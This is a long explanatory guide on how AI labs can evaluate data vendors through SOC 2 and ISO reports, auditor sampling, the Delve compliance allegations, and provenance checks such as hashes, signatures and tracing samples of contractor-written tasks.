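A SOC 2 report covers a named system, which may be only part of the company. METR's system includes the machines that run evaluations, the storage for results, a website for viewing them, and a service called Middleman that relays requests to AI models. It also includes the tools METR uses to release software, store secret keys and raise alerts. METR leaves out developer sandboxes, where programmers try out code, and accounts it doesn't use for live work. A lab that gave METR an unreleased model would need to know whether anyone can reach the model from those sandboxes.

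A reviewer should look for two systems in a data vendor's report, the platform that recruits and pays contractors and the one where they do the labs' work. A vendor that began as a hiring business may have written its system description mainly about the first. Its report could then show no exceptions even though the auditor never tested the system where contractors read rubrics and write tasks.

With an inventory like the one for Tarnholm, the check is fairly mechanical. For each row, the reviewer finds the system that holds the item and looks for that system in the description. The description should cover the interview recordings, the contractor platform, the code store with the graders, documents and chat, and the password store with the key to Lab C's snapshot. It usually has a table of software. METR's table includes Slack for internal messages, GitHub for code and Bitwarden for passwords.

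If a row is missing, the reviewer should ask the vendor about it and not assume that a general phrase covers it. METR and QuesTek exclude anything that supports their service only "indirectly". A manager at a data vendor might sincerely think of chat as indirect support, even though project instructions pass through it every day.

The boundary also applies to people. Contractors do most of the work on a data vendor's product, whereas in most companies they are a handful of outside programmers or consultants. METR's control list requires employees to pass a background check, accept a code of conduct and complete security training, but contractors only have to sign a confidentiality agreement. A data vendor with the same list could have a clean report that covers 150 office staff but provides almost no information about 2,000 contractors.

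### Suppliers and customers outside the examination

Almost every vendor rents its servers from a cloud company, and most reports handle this with a carve-out. The vendor names the cloud company and lists what it expects that company to do, but the auditor does not examine the company's controls. In the alternative, the inclusive method, the auditor examines those controls too.

Under METR's carve-out, AWS is responsible for guarding the data centres and destroying old hardware. METR checks on this by reviewing AWS's SOC 2 report every year. This is sensible, because AWS is unlikely to let each customer's auditor walk through its buildings.

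The risk is in duties that neither side takes on. METR's description assigns "designing and configuring" the architecture of METR's system to AWS, while QuesTek's description assigns the same task to QuesTek. Cloud customers normally configure their own storage and access rules, so METR's wording may just be loose. A reviewer who sees similar wording in a data vendor's report should still ask who decides which files are public, since a mistake could expose every rubric the vendor holds.

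METR names AWS as its only carved-out supplier, but its software table also lists Auth0 for managing identities, Checkr for background checks and Hugging Face for access to models and datasets. METR's own review of its suppliers is the main control over all of these. Tarnholm would probably treat its identity-checking, payment and monitoring firms the same way. The reviewer should ask for the latest SOC 2 report from each supplier that holds sensitive data and check that the period it covers overlaps with that of Tarnholm's report.

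A report may also assign duties to the customer, under the heading "complementary user entity controls". QuesTek, for example, expects its customers to give the right people access and remove it later, keep their contact details current, follow their contracts, and report problems. The auditor's conclusions assume that customers do all this. If a lab forgets to close the account of an employee who has moved to a competitor, the lab is responsible for the resulting security gap.

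METR writes that its controls need no such help from customers, but a lab should be cautious about assuming it has nothing to do. If METR or a data vendor holds a key to an unreleased model, the lab still has to revoke the key when the work ends. The lab should make someone responsible for each duty on the list. If the vendor says there are none, the lab should write its own list.

### The table of tests

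METR's table lists each control's number and description. A Type II report adds the auditor's test and the result. These rows, shortened from QuesTek's table, show the range of tests and results.

| Control | What the auditor did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove leavers' access to infrastructure and code within one business day | Inspected tickets for a sample of leavers | 2 of 4 late |
| Enforce the password policy on every system | Inspected the settings of six high-risk systems | 1 of 6 broke the policy |
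| Have a second person review each code change | Inspected tickets for a sample of changes | No exceptions |
| Have new contractors accept the code of conduct | Asked managers and checked the staff list, which showed no new contractors | No test |
| Review critical suppliers' compliance reports every year | Inspected the reports and the review records | No exceptions |

Auditors test a control by asking staff about it, watching it in action, inspecting documents, or carrying it out again themselves. Asking is the weakest test because the auditor learns only what staff believe or choose to say. The strength of an inspection depends on the document. For example, QuesTek's auditor read the access control policy to confirm that it required an annual review, which establishes that QuesTek has a policy. The auditor also read the records of that year's review, which are evidence that someone carried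 it out.

"No testing performed" is easy to miss because it isn't a failure. QuesTek hired no contractors during the year, so its auditor had no reason to check whether new contractors accepted the security policies or completed training. The same phrase would be alarming in the report of a data vendor with thousands of contractors. The auditor would have had contractors to test, so the vendor must have defined "contractor" to exclude them.

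The number of lines marked "No exceptions noted" is also a poor measure of how much the auditor did, because companies reuse one control for several criteria. METR's supplier programme, for example, appears under six criteria. Failures repeat in the same way. QuesTek was late to remove access for people who had left, and that failure accounts for four entries.

A Type II examination of METR would test commitments that so far exist only in writing: to remove leavers' access within three days, review access every quarter, and apply critical security patches within three days. An auditor could compare each leaver's departure date with the date METR closed their accounts. With about 30 staff, METR might have only two or three leavers in a year, and if nobody left, the auditor couldn't test whether it removes access on time.

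A Type II report might not cover the protections a lab cares about most. METR says that code names, separation of information between teams, quick data deletion and encryption on the user's own device before storage "have been used" to protect partners' data, but its control table doesn't mention code names, separation between teams or encryption on the user's device. A lab that relies on such measures should ask for them to be added to the table so that the auditor tests them the following year.

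### What a sample can miss

Auditors often test a sample because checking every event would take too long. Suppose Tarnholm closed 250 accounts during the year and failed to do so on time in ten cases. The auditor picks 25 at random, so 225 go unexamined. The sample looks clean only if all ten failures are among those 225. The first has a 225 in 250 chance of being there, the second then has a 224 in 249 chance, and so on through the tenth:

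(225/250) × (224/249) × … × (216/241) ≈ 0.34

The auditor therefore has about a 34% chance of finding nothing wrong, even though one removal in 25 failed. To bring that chance below 5%, the auditor would have to examine 64 of the 250 removals.

In a larger workforce, the same failure rate leaves more accounts exposed. If all 2,000 of Tarnholm's contractors left during the year and the same 4% kept their access too long, a sample of 25 would miss every case about 36% of the time, almost the same chance as before. But 80 accounts would now be open to misuse, any one of which would be enough for an intruder.

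Prog Leasing's auditor checked 25 new hires and found that three had not acknowledged the code of conduct. That is 12% of the sample, but if the auditor picked the hires at random, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. A sample of 25 with no failures also leaves the true rate uncertain. If 11% of all cases had failed, the auditor would still see no failures about one time in twenty.

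A lab can run more thorough checks of its own on the controls it cares about most. For example, it could ask Tarnholm for a list of when contractors left the lab's projects and a list of when their access ended. A short script can compare the two lists for every contractor. The check depends on the lists being complete, and Tarnholm produces both, so the lab might also test whether a few old accounts still work, with Tarnholm's permission.

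### Exceptions and management's replies

When a test finds a failure, the auditor records an exception in the table. Readers who stop at the opinion can miss very large exceptions. QuesTek and Prog Leasing both received unqualified opinions, but QuesTek fixed 45 of 46 critical vulnerabilities after its own deadline, along with 917 of 932 in the next most serious group. Prog Leasing's auditor sampled 25 critical vulnerabilities and found that the company had been late with every one.

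An auditor can reach that conclusion if it decides that other controls made up for the failure, or that the failure wasn't serious enough to undermine the company's commitments as a whole. Neither auditor explains its reasoning in its letter. A lab has no reason to adopt the same judgment, because it is asking a narrower question. A year of unpatched critical flaws could disqualify a vendor that stores unreleased tasks, even if the auditor found the overall system adequate.

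The reviewer should work out how many cases the auditor tested, how many failed, and which items in the inventory the control protects. Four access removals is a tiny sample, but two were late, and the control also covers access to infrastructure and code. A similar failure at Tarnholm could let a former employee alter the graders.

Managers can respond to exceptions in a final section, which the auditor doesn't examine. Some responses report a fix, as when QuesTek wrote that it had changed the settings on the one system with weak passwords. A customer could confirm that change with a screenshot. Other responses describe a continuing problem. Prog Leasing wrote that it had no dedicated team for fixing vulnerabilities until the middle of the year, and that it would keep missing its 30-day deadline until it cleared the backlog. A Prog Leasing customer should ask how large the backlog is now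 before relying on the report.

In its reply about late fixes, QuesTek said that the outside IT firm handling them had stopped sending monthly reports and then gone out of business. QuesTek's description names only AWS and Microsoft Azure as carved-out suppliers. Its auditor noted no exceptions in the supplier controls for the same year, having inspected a supplier directory, a policy, and critical suppliers' compliance reports and found them all in order. A reviewer checking how well a data vendor manages its suppliers should ask which outside firms do its security work, when each last reported, and who would take over if one closed.

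## Why a clean SOC 2 report admits a vendor but does not rank it

Suppose a lab is choosing among 100 data vendors. Sixty are sound, meaning that their security would keep most intruders away from the lab's material, and 40 are weak. Suppose also that 95% of the sound vendors and 80% of the weak ones have a clean SOC 2 report. These figures are made up, since nobody has published the real ones.

On these figures, 57 sound vendors and 32 weak ones hold a report. A vendor picked at random from those 89 has a 64% chance of being sound, only slightly above the 60% the lab started with. The lab learns more when a vendor has no report. Only 3 sound vendors and 8 weak ones lack one, so a vendor without a report has only a 27% chance of being sound.

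Requiring the report as a condition of entry therefore makes sense. The requirement removes 8 weak vendors, along with 3 sound ones, but it doesn't help the lab choose among the 89 that remain. If the lab shortlisted five of them at random, the chance that all five were sound would be only about 10%.

The result depends mostly on how many weak vendors manage to get a report:

| Sound vendors with a clean report | Weak vendors with one | Chance that a holder is sound | Chance that a vendor without one is sound |
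|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 60% | 60% |
| 95% | 80% | 64% | 27% |
| 95% | 50% | 74% | 13% |
| 95% | 20% | 88% | 9% |
| 40% | 30% | 67% | 56% |

The lab starts with 60 sound vendors to 40 weak ones, so the odds that a vendor is sound are 1.5 to 1. Because 95% of sound vendors and 80% of weak ones can get a report, having one multiplies those odds by 95/80, or about 1.19. That gives 1.78 to 1, or 64%. For the lab to be 90% confident that a vendor with a report is sound, the odds would have to reach 9 to 1, six times the starting odds. That would happen only if no more than about 16% of weak vendors could get a report.

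The last row of the table is closer to the market for RL environments, where many start-ups are too new to have finished an audit. Requiring a report there would exclude 64 of the 100 vendors, and 36 of those 64 (56%) would be sound, compared with 60% of all the vendors. A lab buying from such companies would probably do better to waive the report and check a few controls itself.

The lab can learn much more from reading the report than from knowing that it exists. Suppose the reviewer checks whether each of the 89 reports covers the platform where contractors do the lab's work, and 70% of the sound vendors pass but only 30% of the weak ones do. About 40 sound vendors and 10 weak ones would pass, so a vendor that passed would have roughly an 80% chance of being sound.

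### How a weak vendor gets a clean report

Vendors choose which systems their SOC 2 reports cover, so a weak vendor can leave out its worst one. Reports have also become much easier to get. Pelaseyed (2025), in *SOC-2 is table stakes now. Here's what actually matters for AI products*, writes that a report used to set a company apart, until software from firms such as Vanta and Drata put one within reach of almost any start-up. Pelaseyed says that SOC 2 "gets you in the door" but "doesn't close the deal," and that buyers now look at the report and ask what else the seller has.

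Pelaseyed's company tests AI agents for security, so it gains when buyers want more than SOC 2. But a company that profits from SOC 2 also describes the report as something buyers require. *While tech week talks AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the compliance firm Scytale hired billboards and a truck during New York's Tech Week to warn start-ups that customers were asking for a report they didn't have.

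A SOC 2 report can be cheap. In *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an anonymous customer of the compliance start-up Delve says the company first offered SOC 2 for $15,000, then dropped the price to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a penetration test included, when the customer threatened to go elsewhere. A data vendor with a $300,000 quarterly contract would earn that back in about two days.

A credential separates good sellers from bad ones only if the bad ones find it harder to get. Sound companies used to find SOC 2 easier to get because they already had most of the controls and the records to prove it. Ready-made policies and forms have narrowed that gap, because they save the most time for companies that had nothing in place.

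The vendor also chooses and pays its auditor. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but in SOC 2 work a software company often acts as an intermediary between the vendor and the auditor. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists arrangements that can threaten the auditor's independence. The software company may refer a large share of the auditor's clients, sell the audit as part of a package and set its fee, or impose a fixed deadline. An auditor that relies on those referrals could lose much of its business if it reports too many failures.

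A lab should ask who introduced the auditor to the vendor, who set the fee, and how many reports the firm signs in a year. Suppose an audit firm signs 500 reports a year and has five examiners who each work 1,800 hours. They have an average of 18 hours for each report. If a report covers 100 controls, they have less than 11 minutes to test each one, even if they spend no time on planning or writing.

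### The Delve allegations

Delve sells compliance software. In December 2025 someone anonymously emailed a few hundred of its clients to say that Delve had exposed their audit reports through a public spreadsheet and that the reports were fraudulent. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve's chief executive confirmed the leak a few days later but told clients that their reports were still valid.

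DeepDelver, who worked for one of those clients, published a long set of allegations in March 2026 after exchanging information with people at other clients. According to DeepDelver, Delve gave customers prefilled evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. Delve also allegedly drafted the auditors' conclusions and relied on a few audit firms to sign them.

DeepDelver admits that the author's company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. That part of the account is easier to believe because it embarrasses the author. The admission also means that at least one customer knew some of its paperwork was false.

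The best-known evidence comes from leaked SOC 2 reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an analysis that found nearly identical boilerplate, including the same grammatical errors, in 493 of the 494 reports (99.8%). All 259 Type II reports had identical auditor's conclusions, including a sentence with the same missing word.

Shared wording is weaker evidence than it looks, because auditors' letters follow a standard form and a firm that audits many similar start-ups will naturally reuse its text. The repeated mistakes strongly suggest that the reports came from one template, but they don't show whether anyone tested the controls. A more serious allegation is that someone wrote the conclusions before the audit periods had ended, when no auditor could have known the results. Drafts with reliable dates could settle whether this happened.

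Delve denies the allegations. It says that it doesn't issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that customers may choose their own auditors. It also says that its supposedly prefilled evidence consists of standard templates. If Delve is right, the main question is what the auditors did before they signed, and only their working papers would show that.

Y Combinator cut ties with Delve in early April. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026) says Y Combinator asked the founders to leave after a further allegation that Delve had sold another company's open-source software as its own. An investor can drop a company because it has lost trust in the founders, so the decision doesn't establish that the reports were false. Delve said in a statement carried by Infinity Compliance that it would keep operating and offer every customer a free re-audit.

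No court, regulator or professional body appears to have published a finding on the allegations. According to Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, such practices are probably not the norm, but nobody can tell how common they are.

LiteLLM, whose software attackers used to reach Mercor, had reportedly obtained its certifications through Delve. Its chief executive, Dholakia, later announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would redo its SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 work with Vanta and look for independent auditors. The announcement doesn't mention Delve. The switch is not evidence that the earlier certifications were false, or that a stricter audit would have stopped the attack.

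Fabricated reports would also make genuine ones less useful. Suppose only half of the 40 weak vendors could earn a clean report honestly. A vendor with a report would then have a 74% chance of being sound. If half of the remaining weak vendors bought a fabricated report, that chance would fall to 66%, and honest vendors would have no quick way to show that their reports were genuine.

A lab that learns a vendor's report is worthless shouldn't assume the vendor is weak, since the vendor may have believed it was paying for a real audit. In the invented market, the lab's estimate returns to roughly 60%, and the lab has to assess the vendor some other way.

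### Where the accountants' warnings come from

A warning about "fast and easy" SOC 2 reports comes from *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, a feature by a freelance writer in the February 2026 issue of the Journal of Accountancy. The feature quotes several members of the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, including its chair, Sean Linton. An August 2026 note on SOC 2 and AI from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, wrongly attributes the warning to an AICPA committee.

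These members know the work well, but their firms compete with cheap, high-volume auditors. One of them, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman, said that any five reports from such an auditor would be identical apart from the client's logo. The feature gives no count of such reports.

The AICPA has since issued guidance itself. Its *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026) advised auditors in April on their dealings with software companies, and its Peer Review Board followed in May with guidance for peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect one another's firms. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that inspecting a single SOC 2 audit often does not reveal copying. A reviewer who sees signs of trouble, such as unreasonably short timelines, could pull about five audits led by different partners and compare them. Identical risk assessments, sample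 sizes and tests would suggest that the firm had not followed professional standards.

A lab with 25 vendors is better placed than most outsiders to do something similar, because it probably has several reports from the same audit firm. It can check whether those reports list the same risks and tests for companies as different as a marketplace with thousands of contractors and a 20-person environment start-up.

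Some accountants sign reports without being enrolled in peer review, so no peer reviewer checks their work. In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, a vice president at the AICPA, said that accountants who sign fraudulent reports without being enrolled are breaking state law. Before relying on a report from an unfamiliar firm, a lab should confirm the firm's licence and ask for its latest peer review.

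In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver, an accountant, doubts that anyone is watching SOC 2 auditors closely enough. Oliver points to BF Borgers, an audit firm that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged with fabricating audit documents behind more than 1,500 filings. The regulator that inspects auditors of public companies had found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 BF Borgers audits it examined. The misconduct went on for years even though that market has a dedicated inspector. The SEC would not normally be involved when a private start-up shows a SOC 2 report to a private customer.

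### What the criteria leave out about AI

None of the current Trust Services Criteria deals specifically with AI. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's note, auditors improvise when deciding what evidence to ask for. One auditor might ask a vendor for a record of every change to its AI interviewer, while another might accept a written policy on responsible use from a different vendor. Both vendors could receive clean reports, and a lab comparing them would need to read the auditors' tests to notice the difference.

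The gap also affects the data a vendor sells. State of AI, an anonymous online guide, says that a SOC 2 report covers the confidentiality of training data but not copyright, consent or licensing. A vendor could therefore keep stolen books in a secure database and still get a clean report.

The AICPA has proposed new SOC 2 criteria, which are open for public comment until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). The draft reduces the number of criteria from 61 to 50 and keeps the same five categories, according to Fitzgerald's summary for Secureframe, which sells compliance software (2026, *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). It adds no separate AI criterion, but one analysis that Fitzgerald cites found AI in the points of focus for 17 of the 50.

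Several of the changes would matter to a data vendor:

- New points of focus cover the management of training data and data poisoning, which means tampering with data to change what a model learns.
- Change management grows from one criterion to three, which could prompt closer checks on who may alter a grader.
- The vendor-management criterion would cover third-party components as well as suppliers. A free software library might never go through a purchasing department, yet an attacker can use it to get in.

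Points of focus are optional, however, so an auditor could still issue a clean opinion on a vendor that had ignored data poisoning. Fitzgerald also notes that guidance on applying the criteria to AI is unfinished, so some improvisation will probably continue.

If the AICPA adopts the draft, it will apply to audits that begin on or after 31 December 2027, although vendors may adopt it earlier. A Type II report covering all of 2028 would reach customers in early 2029. The draft would also renumber the criteria, moving access controls from CC6 to CC5 and change management from CC8 to CC7.

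O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* that the institute has proposed a separate update to the rules for describing a system. Those rules could matter as much to a lab, because they determine how much a vendor must disclose about what its report covers.

### What the report is good for

When a data vendor's security is weak, a lab mostly fears ordinary theft. An intruder who copies rubrics uses a stolen password or an account that someone forgot to close, and SOC 2's existing criteria cover both. A key to an unreleased model is a credential like any other, so an auditor can test how the vendor protects it without an AI-specific criterion. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* similarly argues for fitting AI risks into the existing framework. Baker Tilly performs these audits and so has an interest in that conclusion, but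 the argument seems right for theft and access. It works less well for poisoned data, because an auditor who has never seen a grader may not know what to look for.

Pawlicki defends the report more broadly, saying that a properly performed SOC 2 examination gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements and that most companies hire credible firms to do it. She represents the institute that owns SOC 2, and she gave no figures to support "most". But she also said that a fabricated report has no value at all.

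Audits also reveal failures that customers would otherwise never hear about, such as QuesTek's delays in closing former employees' accounts. A vendor that expects another audit next year has a reason to close accounts on time.

Even DeepDelver's account partly supports the idea that preparing for an audit imposes basic discipline. Employees at DeepDelver's company each spent about two hours on the process, which included securing their laptops, starting a background check and taking security training. Although DeepDelver considered the programme as a whole fake, those steps were real. At a start-up with 20 employees and no security team, the audit may be the first time anyone writes down who has access to what.

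### Whether certified companies have fewer breaches

There seems to be no good public study of whether companies with a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate suffer fewer breaches. SOC 2 would be particularly hard to study because the reports are confidential, so researchers have no complete list of the companies that hold one. Researchers would also miss breaches that companies never disclosed or noticed.

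Comparing breach rates at certified and uncertified companies could mislead in either direction. Companies that hold a lot of valuable data are more likely to need a certificate and more likely to attract attackers, so certified companies might have more breaches even if the audit helped them. Some companies also get certified only after a breach. But companies that already care about security may seek certification voluntarily, and the comparison would then attribute to the certificate the effect of precautions they would have taken anyway.

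Serious breaches are also too rare for a small study to show whether certification prevents them. Suppose 3% of uncertified companies have a serious breach in a given year, and certification reduces the rate to 2%. A study would need about 3,800 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. There aren't that many data vendors in the world, so the study would have to draw on software companies generally.

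Insurers are probably best placed to do the research, because they can ask applicants which certificates they hold and later see which applicants file claims. Until someone publishes such figures, a lab shouldn't accept an assertion that certification makes a breach less likely by some percentage.

### Other certificates

ISO 27001 is the usual alternative to SOC 2. It covers a company's overall security management, including how it identifies risks and decides what to do about them. A certification body audits the company and issues a certificate, normally valid for three years with annual checks. The certificate identifies the part of the company it covers but doesn't list the auditor's tests or the failures found. A lab should also ask for the statement of applicability, in which the company lists the controls it uses and explains why it left others out.

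ISO 27001 has the same basic weakness as SOC 2, because the data vendor decides how much of its company to include. Fabrication is also a risk, since the Delve allegations concern ISO 27001 certificates as well as SOC 2 reports.

ISO 42001 applies the same approach to AI and, according to State of AI, adds 38 AI controls. Some of them govern how a company acquires data for AI systems, checks its quality and records its provenance, so the standard covers some of what SOC 2 misses. But a certificate covers the company's process for recording provenance, so a lab still has to check whether the records for a particular batch are true.

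The AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) now offer an AI assurance scheme that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The scheme dates from October 2026, so it has no track record yet.

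| Scheme | What the lab can read | What it adds for a data vendor | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | The auditor's tests, results and exceptions | Evidence that access controls worked over a period | Rights to the data; systems outside the boundary |
| ISO 27001 | A certificate and the list of chosen controls | A review of how the whole security programme is run | How often individual controls failed |
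| ISO 42001 | A certificate and the list of chosen controls | Rules for acquiring AI data and recording its provenance | Whether the record for a given batch is true |
| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | A SOC 2 report and the AI certification | A review of any AI agents the vendor runs | Most work that people do by hand |

A lab that can ask for only one of these should usually choose the SOC 2 Type II report, because it contains the most detail to check. ISO 42001 is the most useful addition for a vendor that sells licensed data. The AIUC scheme makes more sense for a marketplace that uses an AI to interview thousands of applicants, since the AI handles their personal data and helps decide who works on the lab's tasks.

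## Checking where the data came from

A data vendor with excellent security can still deliver tasks that a contractor copied from a former employer or pasted from a chatbot. To find them, a lab has to check the provenance of the data itself, batch by batch. The check covers four questions:

- May the lab use the data?
- Who made it?
- Has anyone altered it since?
- Has the vendor sold it to someone else, and does it contain test questions?

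The lab has to answer each question separately. For example, a verified expert may write an original task that nobody tampers with, but the vendor may then sell it to two labs that each paid for exclusivity.

### Permission, authorship and resale

The seller of licensed data is often not its author. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas documented 24 major data deals, of which only 7 paid the people who created the data. The other 17 paid only intermediaries, such as publishers and platforms. A lab should ask how the seller got its rights before relying on the licence.

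When a vendor commissions a task, its agreement with the contractor should transfer the rights to the work, but a contractor can't transfer rights that belong to somebody else. Suppose a former bank analyst builds a spreadsheet task around a valuation model from an old job. The analyst may have broken a confidentiality agreement, and the lab would be training on the bank's work without knowing it. The vendor can reduce this risk by blocking uploads and having contractors build their files on its platform. The lab can also check a spreadsheet's properties, which sometimes contain the name of the company where it was created.

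The neolab researcher who worried about contractors using language models also asked Barber and Denain how to make sure contractors are "actually verified". The person who passes an identity check may not be the one who does the work. For example, a physician could pass the check and then rent the account to a student. To catch this, the vendor can ask for a new selfie at random times during a shift, or look for accounts that log in from two distant cities within an hour.

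Most data licences are non-exclusive, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, so a lab that didn't pay for exclusivity should assume that its rivals can buy the same data. Even a lab that paid can't confirm exclusivity by reading the tasks, but it can at least check for duplicates across its own vendors' deliveries, since a contractor who works for two of them might submit the same task to both.

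The lab should also search each delivery for questions from the tests it uses to measure its models. An exact search misses reworded questions. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other US and allied agencies, recommends techniques such as fuzzy matching for finding near-duplicates, and these would work here too. The lab should run the search itself, because sending its private test questions to the vendor would expose them.

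### A provenance record for one task

The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, has proposed eight kinds of information that should accompany data. Jotup's *Leading Corporations Introduce Data Provenance Standards*, a repost of the alliance's announcement, lists them as source, legal rights, privacy and protection, generation date, data type, generation method, intended use and restrictions, and lineage (the data's history). A data vendor needs a few more fields for each task, such as the author's identity check and any AI tools the author used.

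The record below is for an invented task that Tarnholm Data sells to Lab C. The last column matters most to an auditor because it shows where to find evidence that doesn't depend on the record.

| Field | Entry | Evidence elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Task C-04417, version 3: correct a depreciation schedule. Prompt, workbook, reference solution and grader | Delivered files |
| Author | Contractor 0731, accountant | Identity check of 2 September; accounting licence |
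| Rights | Contractor to Tarnholm; Tarnholm to Lab C | Contractor's agreement, signed 2 September; Lab C's contract |
| Outside material | None; author invented all names and figures | Author's signed statement |
| Personal data | None | Reviewer's notes |
| Date and method | Written on Tarnholm's platform, 14 September 2026, 09:10 to 12:55 | Platform log; payment for 3.75 hours |
| AI tools | Spelling correction only | Author's statement; screenshots |
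| Changes | 17 September: author fixed a formula. 18 September: engineer 0058 tightened the grader | Saved versions 1 to 3, each signed |
| Hashes | One code for each version | Lab C's own copy of the codes |
| Permitted use | RL training, exclusive to Lab C | Lab C's contract; Tarnholm's sales records |
| Test-question search | No match | Lab C's search results |
| Delivery | 25 September 2026 | Lab C's receipt |

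Tarnholm identifies people by number and keeps their names in a separate system, so a leak of these records wouldn't immediately reveal who worked on a confidential project. The payment is some of the stronger evidence because an outside firm also has a record of it. The entries for outside material and AI tools are the weakest because they rely mainly on the author's own account.

### What hashes and signatures prove

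A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the code has 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. If Tarnholm calculates a task file's hash when the contractor submits it, and Lab C calculates the same hash from the file it receives, the two files are identical.

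An intruder who can change the task in Tarnholm's database can probably change the stored hash too. A digital signature makes such changes much harder to hide. Tarnholm uses a secret key to produce a signature from the hash, and Lab C uses a matching public key to check it. The intruder can't produce a valid signature for the altered file without the secret key, so Tarnholm should store the key separately from the tasks.

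NSA guidance recommends signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign the new version. It also recommends a signed, append-only database, where people can add entries but can't edit old ones. One way to build this is to include in each entry the hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry would change every later hash. If Tarnholm sends Lab C the latest hash every evening, even Tarnholm's managers can't secretly rewrite last week's records. The guidance advises checking the database at the start of each training run and stopping the run if the check fails.

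If Tarnholm waits until delivery to calculate the first hash, a match shows only that the file didn't change during the transfer. Someone could have altered the grader in the 11 days since the contractor submitted it.

Hashes and signatures can't show that the first entry was true. If contractor 0731 pasted the task from a chatbot but declared only spelling correction, the hash preserves the false statement. A signature shows only which key someone used, so a student on a rented account would sign as the physician. NSA guidance similarly warns that content credentials, which are signed metadata attached to media, give useful context but can't establish that the content is true.

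### Tracing a sample back to its source

An auditor has to test the first entries against evidence from outside the record. Lab C could do it this way:

1. After delivery, Lab C numbers the tasks and has a computer pick 60 at random. Tarnholm doesn't see the selection in advance.
2. Tarnholm has two working days to produce the evidence for all 60, which leaves little time to invent missing documents.
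3. For each task, the reviewer finds the person who made it, a contract that person signed before starting, and a working log that shows when they opened, saved and submitted the task.
4. The reviewer compares the log with the payment record and recalculates the hash.
5. The reviewer counts the tasks with a break, meaning a link that is missing or that contradicts another.

Both sides should agree beforehand on what counts as a break, such as an unsigned contract or a log that records a four-hour task as finished in six minutes. The reviewer doesn't need copies of anyone's passport, since Tarnholm can show the identity check on a screen with the document number covered.

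Suppose the reviewer finds no breaks. If 5% of all the tasks had one, the chance of drawing 60 without any would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046, or 4.6%.

Lab C can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 5%. For a sample with no breaks, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items. One break among the 60 would raise the limit to about 7.7%.

Even with 60 clean items, the upper limit on the rate of tasks that nobody could trace properly would be just under 5%, or almost 250 tasks in a delivery of 5,000. To lower that limit to 1%, Lab C would need about 300 clean items. At 20 minutes per item, tracing them would take 100 hours instead of 20. A sensible compromise would be to trace 60 items from a vendor's first delivery and continue to 300 if the reviewer finds any break or if the lab plans to use the data for something sensitive.

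A random sample also tends to pick the busiest contractors. Someone who wrote only five of the 5,000 tasks has about a 6% chance of appearing in it. Lab C can add one task from each new contractor, but it should count these separately, because including them would distort the estimate for the whole delivery.

### Contractors who use AI

A lab is most likely to miss a break in provenance when a contractor's identity, contract and log are genuine but the contractor had a chatbot write the task. The lab then pays an expert's rate for work a model can already do. It may also face a legal problem, since some AI companies' terms forbid using their models' answers to train competing models.

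Vendors publish little about how they detect contractors' use of chatbots. The screenshots that Mercor's monitoring program takes could show a chatbot open on the contractor's computer, but not one on a phone. No vendor appears to have published how often its checks succeed, so the best evidence comes from academics who hire people through platforms such as Prolific.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model. The proportion rose to 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers missed some cases. The survey cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using language models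 to answer open-ended questions.

The 44 researchers relied mostly on judgment to spot AI-assisted answers. The signs they mentioned most often were an AI-like writing style and suspiciously fast work (28 researchers each), and 14 had noticed different workers submitting very similar answers. Only 5 used automated detectors. Existing detectors are much less accurate on paraphrased text, and they perform poorly on text that a person and a model wrote together. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably separate human answers from AI-assisted ones in this kind of work.

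About 31 of the 44 researchers who found AI-written answers had taken precautions. Most had warned participants not to use AI or added attention checks, and about a third had disabled copying and pasting. These figures can't show how well the precautions worked, because they leave out researchers who found no AI-written answers. Earlier research cited in the survey found that such measures reduce AI use but don't eliminate it.

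Expert contractors may behave differently from crowdworkers. They have better-paid work to lose if a vendor catches them using a chatbot, but it can also save them hours on each task.

Even a fairly good detector would wrongly flag some contractors' work and miss some AI-written tasks. Suppose 200 of 1,000 tasks are AI-written, and a detector catches 70% of those but also flags 5% of the other 800. It would flag 180 tasks, 40 of them written by people, and miss 60 AI-written ones. If a vendor withheld pay for every flagged task, it would be punishing an honest contractor in more than a fifth of the cases.

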